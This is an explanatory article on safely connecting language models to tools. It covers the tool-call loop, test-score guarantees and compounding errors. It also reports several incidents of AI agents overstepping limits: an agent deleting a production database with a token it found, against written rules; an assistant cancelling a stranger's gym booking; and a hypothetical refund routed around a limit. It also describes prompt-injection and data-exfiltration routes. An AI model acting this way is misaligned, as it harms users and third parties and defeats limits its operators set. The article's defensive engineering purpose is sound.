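# Safe staged integration of language models with external tools and APIs

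## How a language model acts through tools

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Tool use means connecting a language model to other software so that some of the text it produces triggers an action, such as a web search, a database query, an email or a payment. In safe staged integration, an organisation starts with few tools and narrow permissions, and adds more when the evidence from the last step justifies it.

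The case for integrating tools in stages starts from the difference between an answer and an action. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage when a person believes it and acts on it, but a wrong refund issued through a tool has already moved the money by the time anyone reads about it. In both cases, the model itself only produces text. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, its 2023 announcement of an early commercial tool system, that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". A separate process has to carry out any instructions in that text, and much of the engineering of safe tool use concerns that process.

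### The tool-call loop

Engineers call this other process the harness. It is ordinary software that passes text to the model, takes text back and does something with it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The text that the harness passes to the model is the prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's message and a record of what has happened so far.

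A tool is a function that runs outside the model at the model's request. It usually wraps an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from others. A payment company's API, for instance, accepts a request to refund a given charge.

A tool call begins with the harness listing the available tools in the prompt. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says these entries go into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's instructions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the code behind the tool, only the schema and later the result, so it has little other information to rely on if the description is wrong.

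Next the model produces a tool call, which is a block of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. One output may contain several calls. At this point, they have not yet had any effect outside the model. OpenAI offers developers a strict mode that forces the arguments to fit the schema, which prevents errors such as a missing field or a word where a number belongs. A refund for the wrong order would still get through, because it also fits the schema.

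The harness then processes the model's request. Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* teaches a sequence in which the application inspects the request, validates it and executes the corresponding function. Execution often requires a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets software act on a service with certain rights. The model's text is turned into action at this step, and a developer can intervene by having the harness drop the call, hold it until a person allows it, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where tool calls cannot affect real systems.

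The harness then adds the result to the prompt as text and runs the model again. It reports failures the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends returning errors, such as a departure date in the past, to the model so that it can correct the arguments and retry. The loop continues until the model produces an output without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit. A language model running in such a loop is an agent. A run is one complete sequence of outputs, calls and results on one task.

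Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the loop down compactly. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

In words, the next action depends on everything the agent has received and done so far, so a figure that the model garbled at the second step can still mislead it at the ninth. The context also combines the firm's own instructions with text from very different sources, such as a stranger's email, and nothing in the notation marks which has authority. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model reads text in a web page, email or file as data but follows it as an instruction.

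### A refund from start to finish

A mail-order firm might give its support assistant four tools, which look up an order, draft an email, send an email and issue a refund. The lookup tool is a read tool because it returns information without changing anything. The tools that send emails and issue refunds are write tools because they change something outside the model. The drafting tool is less obvious, since it adds a draft to the firm's mail system, but no customer sees the draft until a person or program sends it.

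A customer writes that the teapot in order 48213 arrived broken and that she wants her money back. The harness starts a run with a prompt that contains the firm's instructions (refund damaged goods, never more than the price paid), the four tool definitions and the customer's message.

The model's first output is a call to the look-up tool with the order number. The harness checks that the order belongs to the customer who wrote, queries the order database and returns a line of text: one teapot, £38.00, delivered on Tuesday, no refund so far. The harness runs the model again, and this time the output is:

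```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "48213",
    "amount": 38.00,
    "reason": "arrived broken"
  }
}
```

The harness confirms that the amount is no higher than the price paid and sends a request to the payment company's API with the firm's key. The API returns a reference number. The model's third output calls the drafting tool with a short apology and the reference number, and the harness saves the draft. The fourth output calls the sending tool with the draft's number, and the mail server delivers the message. The fifth output is a sentence reporting that the assistant has refunded the order and told the customer. Since this output contains no tool call, the harness ends the run and files the record.

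The model produced five outputs and made four tool calls, and no employee took part. The money moved after the second output. If the model had put another customer's order number into that second call, with an amount below that order's price, a harness that checked only the amount would have passed it on, and the payment company would have received a well-formed request with a genuine key. Ordinary programming can prevent this mistake. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already knows, and uses a refund as its example. If the application has the order number from an earlier step, the code should supply it and the refund tool should not ask the model for it, so that the model can choose whether to request a refund but not which order to refund.

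### Whose rights the model uses

The assistant in this example has no rights of its own. The harness used a password to query the order database and a key to move money through the payment company. Without the key, the model could produce the same refund call, but no money would move. If the key covered every account the firm owns, the possible damage would grow even though the model was unchanged. An agent can do only what its credentials and the software around it allow, so security engineers try to give a program only the rights its present task needs.

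The list of tools shows almost all of what the mail-order assistant can do, but it doesn't show what a model can do with general-purpose tools. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), editing files and controlling a desktop or browser. A shell appears on the list as a single tool, but it lets the model do whatever the account running it can do, including reading the payment key if someone carelessly stored it in a file.

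A firm's control over a tool call also depends on whose computer executes it. Anthropic distinguishes tools that run in the customer's own application from those that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution. When Anthropic runs the tools, the loop usually repeats several times before the customer's software receives a response, which shows calls that have already happened. A firm can check each call before it runs if its own harness executes the call, but for calls on someone else's servers it depends on the operator's checks.

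The service at the other end can enforce limits too. Under the Model Context Protocol, the program that offers the tools may list different tools depending on the caller's credential, so a caller who may only read orders never sees a refund tool. The specification requires the program to validate inputs and control access. It also warns that an identifier returned by a tool, such as one for a shopping basket, is only a name, so the program should check the caller's authorisation each time the identifier is used. Without that check, a model could gain access by copying an identifier into a later call.

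The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a tool's author attach optional labels, including whether the tool only reads and whether its changes are destructive. Software should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes. But the labels are only hints, and the author of a careless or malicious tool can wrongly mark it read-only. Under the protocol, client software should distrust labels unless they come from a trusted source, and whoever connects the tool still has to find out what it does.

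### From calculators to agents

The first widely known experiments used tools that could read data but not change it, which kept them harmless. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning, actions and observations. They also gave it a small Wikipedia API with three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. On a fact-checking test, this raised accuracy to 60.9%, from 56.3% for written reasoning alone. On a test of questions that need several facts, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. When the researchers examined failed attempts on the second test, they found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the failures with the tool. But the tool introduced new kinds of failure. The model now depended on what the search returned,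 which was nothing useful in 23% of the failed attempts with the tool, and it sometimes got stuck repeating the same steps.

A few months later Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to choose its own calls. They had the model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, executed all of them, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Formally, they kept a call if

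*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ,

where *L*⁺ is the prediction error when the model has the call and its result, *L*⁻ is the lower of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. After training on the surviving examples, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on tests of filling in missing facts. The five tools were a question-answering system, a calculator, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a calendar, and all of them only returned information. The method leans on this. It runs every candidate call first and throws out the useless ones afterwards, which nobody could do with a live refund tool.

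In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use services such as Expedia, OpenTable and Instacart. The company began with a small set of users and planned to widen access as it learned more. Its own browsing plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and it ran the model's code in a sandbox without internet access. Its red-teamers, people who attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email. One of them, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". OpenAI has since retired plugins, but the design problems they raised remain.

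Researchers saw that the technique worked easily but that its dangers were poorly understood. In *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried 18 tools, found that the models of the day could often use them with simple prompting, and urged careful consideration before anyone deployed such systems where the stakes were high. Microsoft researchers had announced a plan to make millions of APIs available to language models. In response, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders wrote that sudden access on such a scale could be "a little like letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot" (*LLMs and Tool Use*, Schneier on Security, September 2023).

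They argued that tools that look things up or calculate carry modest risk, that tools that send messages to third parties or operate physical objects carry much more, and that combining the two kinds amplifies the risks of each. They imagined a model that finds a phone number, records its owner's voice, imitates the owner to a bank and empties the account. Each step needs only a simple tool. Judging the four tools one by one is therefore not enough for the mail-order firm, because a look-up tool that can see customers' addresses is riskier when the model also has a sending tool.

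Language models gained access to the millions of APIs through a common standard. Until late 2024, developers generally had to write a separate connection for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single connector instead. A service publishes its tools in a standard form, and any compatible application can list and call them. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits by July 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build on the protocol. The protocol's specification says that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the form of that control to the application's developer.

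Agents are now widely used at work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from inside OpenAI, found that active users of Codex, the company's agent for programming and other computer work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside software development. It also found that more than a tenth of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. In August, the head of Codex said it had more than 20 million active users that week, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*, 2026).

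The mail-order firm can easily connect the assistant. Its engineers have the model, the connector and the API keys, so they could switch on all four tools at once. Or they could begin with the look-up tool and a password that only lets the assistant read orders, and leave the refund key out of the harness until they have some reason to trust the assistant with it. They would have to decide what counts as such a reason, and how much the key should allow when they add it.

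## How tool-using models differ from supervised-learning systems

A high test score is a weaker reason to give the mail-order assistant its refund key than it is to deploy a spam filter. Engineers have trusted such scores for decades in supervised learning, an older and simpler kind of machine learning, because a mathematical result ties the score to how the system will perform in use. That result depends on conditions that a spam filter roughly meets, but a model that acts through tools breaks most of them.

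### What a test score guarantees

In supervised learning, an engineer fits a model to labelled examples, meaning inputs paired with the right answer. For a spam filter, people mark many old emails as spam or not spam, and a program adjusts the model until its answers mostly agree with the marks. The finished filter is a classifier, which gives each new email one of two labels that the engineer fixed in advance.

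A model can match the labels on its training emails by memorising them, so the engineer holds some labelled emails back from training and tests the finished filter on those. The measured error is the share of this test set that the filter mislabels. The firm wants to know the true error, the probability that the filter mislabels a future email, but nobody can observe that directly.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test email as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. The measured error is then the share of "wrong" in *m* tosses, and Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far that share is likely to stray. With probability at least 1 − δ,

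|true error − measured error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2*m*) ).

For 10,000 test emails and 95% confidence, *m* is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69. Dividing this by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the filter mislabels 2% of the test emails, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error is between about 0.6% and 3.4%. Halving the margin requires four times as many emails. If the filter makes no mistakes on the test, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error is at most ln(1/δ)/*m*, or 0.03% here.

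The formula has no term for how the filter works inside, so it holds for a five-line rule as well as for a huge neural network. It does need four conditions:

- The test emails are independent of each other. Ten thousand copies of one newsletter amount to a single test item.
- They come from the same distribution as the emails that the filter will meet later, with the same kinds of message in the same proportions.
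- The engineer finished the filter before looking at the test emails, and the firm then uses that same filter.
- Every email has one right label, and every mistake counts the same.

Langford points out that nobody can verify that the test items are independent draws from the right distribution, so each user has to judge whether the assumption is close enough. In his example of a rain forecast, the assumption holds reasonably well for days that are far apart.

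Engineers often accidentally break the condition that a model be finished before it is tested. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* describes someone who tests a model, then has a better idea, but has no fresh test set for the second model because the old test emails have already influenced its design. After twenty models, she can't rule out that one of the scores is misleading, even if each separately carried 95% confidence.

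### From labels to text to actions

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares traditional AI, standalone language models and tool-using agents on six dimensions, including autonomy, control of resources and effect on the outside world. A similar comparison of three systems that a mail-order firm might own shows where the conditions that a test score depends on become harder to meet.

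| | Spam filter | Chatbot | Assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One of two labels | Any text | Any text, including tool calls |
| Right answer | One, marked in advance | Often several | Often several, reached by different routes |
| Next input | Hardly depends on the last output | Depends on the reader's reply | Depends on what the last tool call did or returned |
| Worst direct effect of hostile text | A wrong label | A false or harmful answer | An action that the attacker chose |
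| What changes its abilities | Retraining | Retraining or a new prompt | Retraining, a new prompt or a new tool |
| Cost of a mistake | A lost or unwanted email | Depends on what the reader does | Depends on the tool and its permissions |

Part of the trouble comes from open-ended text, even without tools. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published a year before OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services, reported that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers make it larger, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

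The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. A test set of fantasy dialogue would not have revealed this, because nobody would have thought to include other subjects. Ganguli and colleagues conceded that systems with open-ended inputs and outputs had existed for decades, but they considered the level of capability and the breadth new.

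Tools let a language model act on other systems as well as produce text. Six cyber security agencies from five countries make this distinction in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They say generative AI commonly makes content "intended for human use or action", while agentic AI connects to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in. The distinction is less clear when someone pastes a chatbot's suggested command into a computer without looking at it, or when a write tool, such as the mail-order firm's drafting tool, produces only text.

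A supervised-learning system can be scored by comparing each output with a correct label, but a customer-service assistant that uses tools may have several acceptable outputs. When a teapot arrives broken, the firm might reasonably refund it, offer a replacement or ask for a photograph. Someone therefore has to judge each answer, and two judges may disagree.

Test items don't match later inputs because the assistant produces part of its own input. The spam filter receives tomorrow's emails whatever labels it gave today's, but if the assistant looks up the wrong order, everything it reads afterwards concerns that order. Logs of how human staff handled complaints contain only the situations that the staff got into. Outsiders write another part of the input, and their text can contain instructions. A spammer who tricks the filter directly gains only a wrong label, while one who tricks the assistant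 might get a refund.

The firm can also change the system without changing the model. If it adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, its earlier score was measured on a different system from the one it now runs. Outsiders can cause such changes too, because they write many of the tool descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

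When a model can use tools, its mistakes vary more in severity, and accuracy doesn't measure this. An assistant that words 2 of every 100 apologies badly and one that sends 2 of every 100 refunds to the wrong person are both 98% accurate.

### Fifty steps at 99%

The refund run needed four tool calls. An agent that reconciles a month of accounts might need fifty. If each step fails with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the run, then the chance of a spoiled run is

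1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or a little over 39%. For four steps it is 3.9%. A per-step score that sounds excellent can therefore belong to an agent that fails two long tasks in five.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no errors drops to *s*. With a success rate of *p* per step, the answer is about ln *s* / ln *p*. At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising the rate to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

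Both calculations assume that steps are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. The independence assumption strongly affects the result. Suppose that 1% of the firm's orders have corrupted records that make every step fail, while all other orders run without failures. The average failure rate per step is still 1%, but only 1% of runs fail. If instead the failures are spread so that no run contains more than one, half of all fifty-step runs fail. A measured rate of 1% per step is therefore compatible with anywhere from 1% to 50% of runs failing, so the 39% figure is only an illustration.

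In practice, agents' failures cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of tests in which METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. In 83% of cases, the repeated attempts all had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Some tasks are hard for a given agent, so trying again helps little.

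Mistakes early in a run can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the totals in the history with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Much larger models performed well with a long, correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

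Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. So past errors lead to more errors only in some models and settings, and an agent's builders can reduce the effect. The task is also artificially simple, with one kind of step and one correct total, although the researchers report the same effect on more realistic agent tests.

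Zhao gave two open models a short and a long version of the same problem, with identical first steps, and used a program to check each step. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared first steps when he asked for twice as many steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A firm that tests its agent on short jobs may therefore overestimate how well it will do even the first steps of a long one.

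It is still unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the failure rate is constant, as in radioactive decay. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task. But Zhao proves that a curve of success rate against task length cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

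### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

Robotics researchers faced a more severe version of the problem before anyone connected a language model to a tool. In imitation learning, an engineer records what an expert does in many situations, trains a classifier to predict the expert's action, and then lets the classifier act. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a racing game in which a person steered a car and a program learned from the images. Such a program can predict the person's steering accurately on those images and still drive badly, because one bad turn can take the car towards the edge of the track, where a competent driver never went, and the program has no examples of how to get back.

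Earlier work by Ross and Bagnell quantifies how mistakes accumulate when a classifier imitates an expert over *T* steps. If the classifier's error rate is ε on situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over a whole run. The expected number would be *T*ε if it kept meeting familiar situations.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. If the error rate per step is ε, the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. A program that never recovers gets that step and all later ones wrong, which is *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Summed over all *t*, the expected number of wrong steps is at most *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1% and fifty steps, a program that met only familiar situations would make half a mistake per run on average, while one that never recovers from its first mistake would get about eleven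 steps wrong.

A language model trained on staff logs can also fail to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the mail-order assistant has refunded the wrong order. The customer writes back that no money has arrived, but the record shows a refund sent to a stranger. Well-trained staff rarely make this mistake, so their logs contain few examples of how to correct it.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. They let the learned program act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, add the answers to the training data and repeat. The number of extra mistakes then grows in proportion to *T* if recovery is possible. The added cost is at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate on situations the program reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost even if the expert takes over immediately. For a badly worded draft, *u* is small because the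 next step can fix it, but for money sent to a stranger it may be the whole sum.

The gap between an imitator's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the run's length only in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can keep this growth proportional to the run's length without querying the expert during training. Their result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual objective when language models learn to predict text. It also requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one set of parameters serves every step, and that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap.

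This is encouraging for training but less useful to someone who has only a test score. Foster and colleagues note that the bound on how badly a run can go, given a measured error rate, cannot be improved in general, even in problems with just three possible states. If the mail-order firm knows only that the assistant agrees with past staff decisions 99% of the time, it cannot rule out the bad case.

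### The argument against relying on accuracy

These points combine into an argument that accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to justify handing over a credential:

1. A test score supports a promise about later use only if the test items resemble the later inputs, the tested system is the one in use, and the count of mistakes reflects what the firm cares about.
2. A tool-using model's later inputs depend on its own actions and on text that outsiders write, so a list of inputs collected beforehand is not a fair sample of them.
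3. New tools and reworded descriptions change the system after the test, without any retraining.
4. Harm depends on which mistake occurs and which tool carries it out, while an accuracy score counts all mistakes alike.
5. Therefore a high accuracy on a fixed list of inputs does not, by itself, limit the harm that the model will do with its tools.

Some of these differences are easier to handle than others. An assistant has little chance to go off course in a run of four calls, so its dependence on its own actions matters less there than in a run of fifty. A disciplined firm can manage changes to the system by freezing the tools and retesting whenever it changes one. It can also count a misdirected refund as a worse error than a clumsy apology. Text from outsiders is harder to handle, because an attacker can study the assistant and write something that no earlier test contained.

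The argument also does not rule out using Hoeffding's inequality, because a test item can be a whole run instead of a single output. The firm could take 10,000 real complaints at random, let the assistant handle each from start to finish in a copy of its systems, and record how much money each run wrongly paid out. If future complaints resemble the sample and the copy behaves like the original, the inequality applies to whole runs, including any wandering by the assistant.

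The formula requires a cap on the loss, however. With refunds capped at £100 per run, the average loss in the test lies within £1.36 of the true average at 95% confidence. With a cap of £10,000 the margin is £136, and for an agent with an unrestricted shell there may be no cap. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore limits the margin of error as well as the damage the agent can do.

Rare disasters are hard to rule out even with this method. After 300 runs without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 500 complaints a day, that could still mean up to about five failures daily.

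### Older systems that also act

A sceptic could object that supervised systems, including the spam filter in this comparison, also influence the data they later receive. Spammers change their wording to get past filters, so future emails differ from the test set. A lender that uses a credit-scoring model doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and its next model is trained on those it accepted. An automatic trading program moves the prices that it reads a moment later. Su and colleagues describe the outputs of traditional AI as "passive", but an automated loan rejection directly affects the applicant.

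Supervised-learning systems have some of the same problems. A program that steered a racing car was an ordinary supervised classifier, but its inputs broke the independence assumption once it started steering. COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, predicted reoffending with 66% accuracy in a set of Florida cases that Ganguli and colleagues re-examined. That figure conceals that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Test sets have also drawn criticism within supervised learning. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports complaints that researchers build models which exploit quirks in the test data and that results transfer poorly to the real world.

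Tool-using models and older systems both face shifting data, feedback, adversaries and errors of unequal severity, and both can trigger actions. They differ on these points in degree, though the difference can be large. A credit model makes one decision per applicant, while an agent may make fifty in a row, each depending on the last. Still, a bank's experience monitoring its credit model is useful for monitoring an agent.

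Two deeper differences concern the system's task and its range of actions. Engineers fix a classifier's possible outputs when they build it, so an applicant cannot add a third option to "approve" and "refuse" by what they write on the form. A language model takes its task from text, so a stranger's email can change that task. Adding a tool also gives the model an ability that nobody trained or tested it for, whereas adding a button to a credit model's interface does not change the score it produces.

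Both are properties of the connected system, and the firm can partly control them. If a harness accepts only the words "spam" and "not spam", the language model behind it is a classifier again, and the test-set guarantee applies under the usual conditions. The mail-order assistant becomes somewhat more like a classifier if the software, rather than the model, supplies the order number and the amount. A customer who hides an instruction in his complaint could then gain, at most, a refund on his own order.

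## How tool access causes harm, and what can be undone

The mail-order assistant can cost the firm money by following instructions hidden in customers' emails. A tool-using model can also make an ordinary mistake, do more than anyone asked, or combine individually harmless tools in a harmful way. A defence against one of these causes often doesn't prevent the others. For example, screening customers' emails for hidden instructions will not catch a wrong order number. Whatever the cause, the size of the loss depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action.

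### Four causes

An honest mistake is a tool call that would have been right if the model's information had been right. For example, the customer with the broken teapot gives her order number as 48213, but the assistant calls the refund tool with 48231 and sends £38 to a stranger who bought a kettle. A harness that checks only the amount lets the call through, because the kettle cost more than £38.

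Overreach is an action beyond what the user or the firm asked for, and it can happen even when all the model's information is correct. Suppose the customer also wants £6 for postage. The harness rejects a refund of £44 because the teapot cost £38, so the assistant finds her old £20 order for tea towels and refunds £6 against that. The order is hers and £6 is less than £20, so every check passes. The firm's accounts now record a problem with the tea towels that never existed, and the assistant has bypassed a limit that the firm set on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) uses the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts like this, which technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intent.

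A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights gets it to act on their behalf. The mail-order firm's customers cannot issue refunds, but the assistant can, because its harness holds the payment key. If a complaint contains a line claiming that head office has approved refunds on eight other orders, and the model follows it, the harness will use the firm's key to pay them. Prompt injection of this kind is a common route, but a legitimate user can also cause the problem without disguising anything. A warehouse temp could open the staff chat window and ask the assistant to refund his sister's order, spending money that the firm never authorised him to spend.

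Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, had a weakness of this type. Its harness allowed network traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes an outside report in which a malicious file caused Claude to upload the user's files through that API to an account the attacker controlled. The upload passed the destination check because it went to Anthropic's servers. The attacker had no right to read the files and relied on Claude's permission to do so. Anthropic then required requests to carry the session token of the user's own virtual machine, which prevents them from reaching other people's accounts.

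The last cause is a combination of tools that are harmless on their own. With both the look-up tool and the sending tool, the mail-order assistant can email a customer's home address to a stranger who asks convincingly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Claude's ordinary chat application has all three, because it keeps memories of past conversations and has a web tool that can read hostile pages and leak data through the addresses it visits.

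Anthropic tried to break the combination by letting the web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that a companion search tool had returned. An attacker could then no longer use a page to make the model append the user's recent answers to a web address and visit it. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found the tool could also follow links embedded in pages, which left a gap. An attacker has to write these links in advance without knowing any secrets, but a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet would be enough to leak a name, because the order in which the tool opens the links can spell it out.

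Honest mistakes and overreach can happen without an attacker. A confused deputy always involves a second person, but that person may not be malicious. The warehouse temp, for example, may sincerely think that staff are allowed to ask for refunds. A harmful combination can happen with or without an attacker. The assistant might send a customer's address to a thief who asked for it, or accidentally paste it into an apology meant for someone else. One incident can have several causes.

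### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers rely on. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent belonged to Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

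Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes part of this. He writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Both agree that a token made for a small job could do nearly anything.

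The backups were deleted along with the data because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

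Two days later, on 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. PocketOS and its customers therefore lost a weekend of normal business and a good deal of labour, but not the three months of records that Crane had feared losing.

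This deletion had at least three causes, and no attacker was involved. The agent overreached, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the project's written rules forbade destructive commands without an explicit request. It also seems to have made a mistake, because it was working on staging but the deletion affected production. Finally, it could both read files and send web requests, which are ordinary abilities for a programming agent but became dangerous together because one of the files contained a powerful token.

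When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it answered that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this answer a confession. It is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the record in its prompt, whether or not that explanation is true. The record of commands is better evidence, and it shows that the written rules were in place and the request went through anyway. This supports Crane's conclusion that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

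### A place on a waiting list

In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported a much smaller case. A man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to websites, calendars, email and payment services. The assistant found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top.

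The assistant replied that the booking system's API did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" (ABC, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*), and the cancellation had gone through. Andrew was now third. When he asked the assistant to undo the change, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The stranger had lost their place at the head of the queue. Andrew later had the assistant write to the software provider about the flaw.

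Whether the assistant overreached depends partly on what Andrew meant by "can you move me up?" If he was making a request, the assistant did roughly what he wanted by a method he had not approved, which is how the Australian Signals Directorate describes it. If he was only asking what was possible, the assistant took an action to answer a question. In either case, he never agreed to have another customer removed.

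The gym's software was also at fault, because it was a confused deputy. It had permission to change every customer's booking and used it for a caller who should only have been able to change his own. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had found the flaw faster than a person would, but had not created it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do such things, and that nobody had specified which model Andrew was using.

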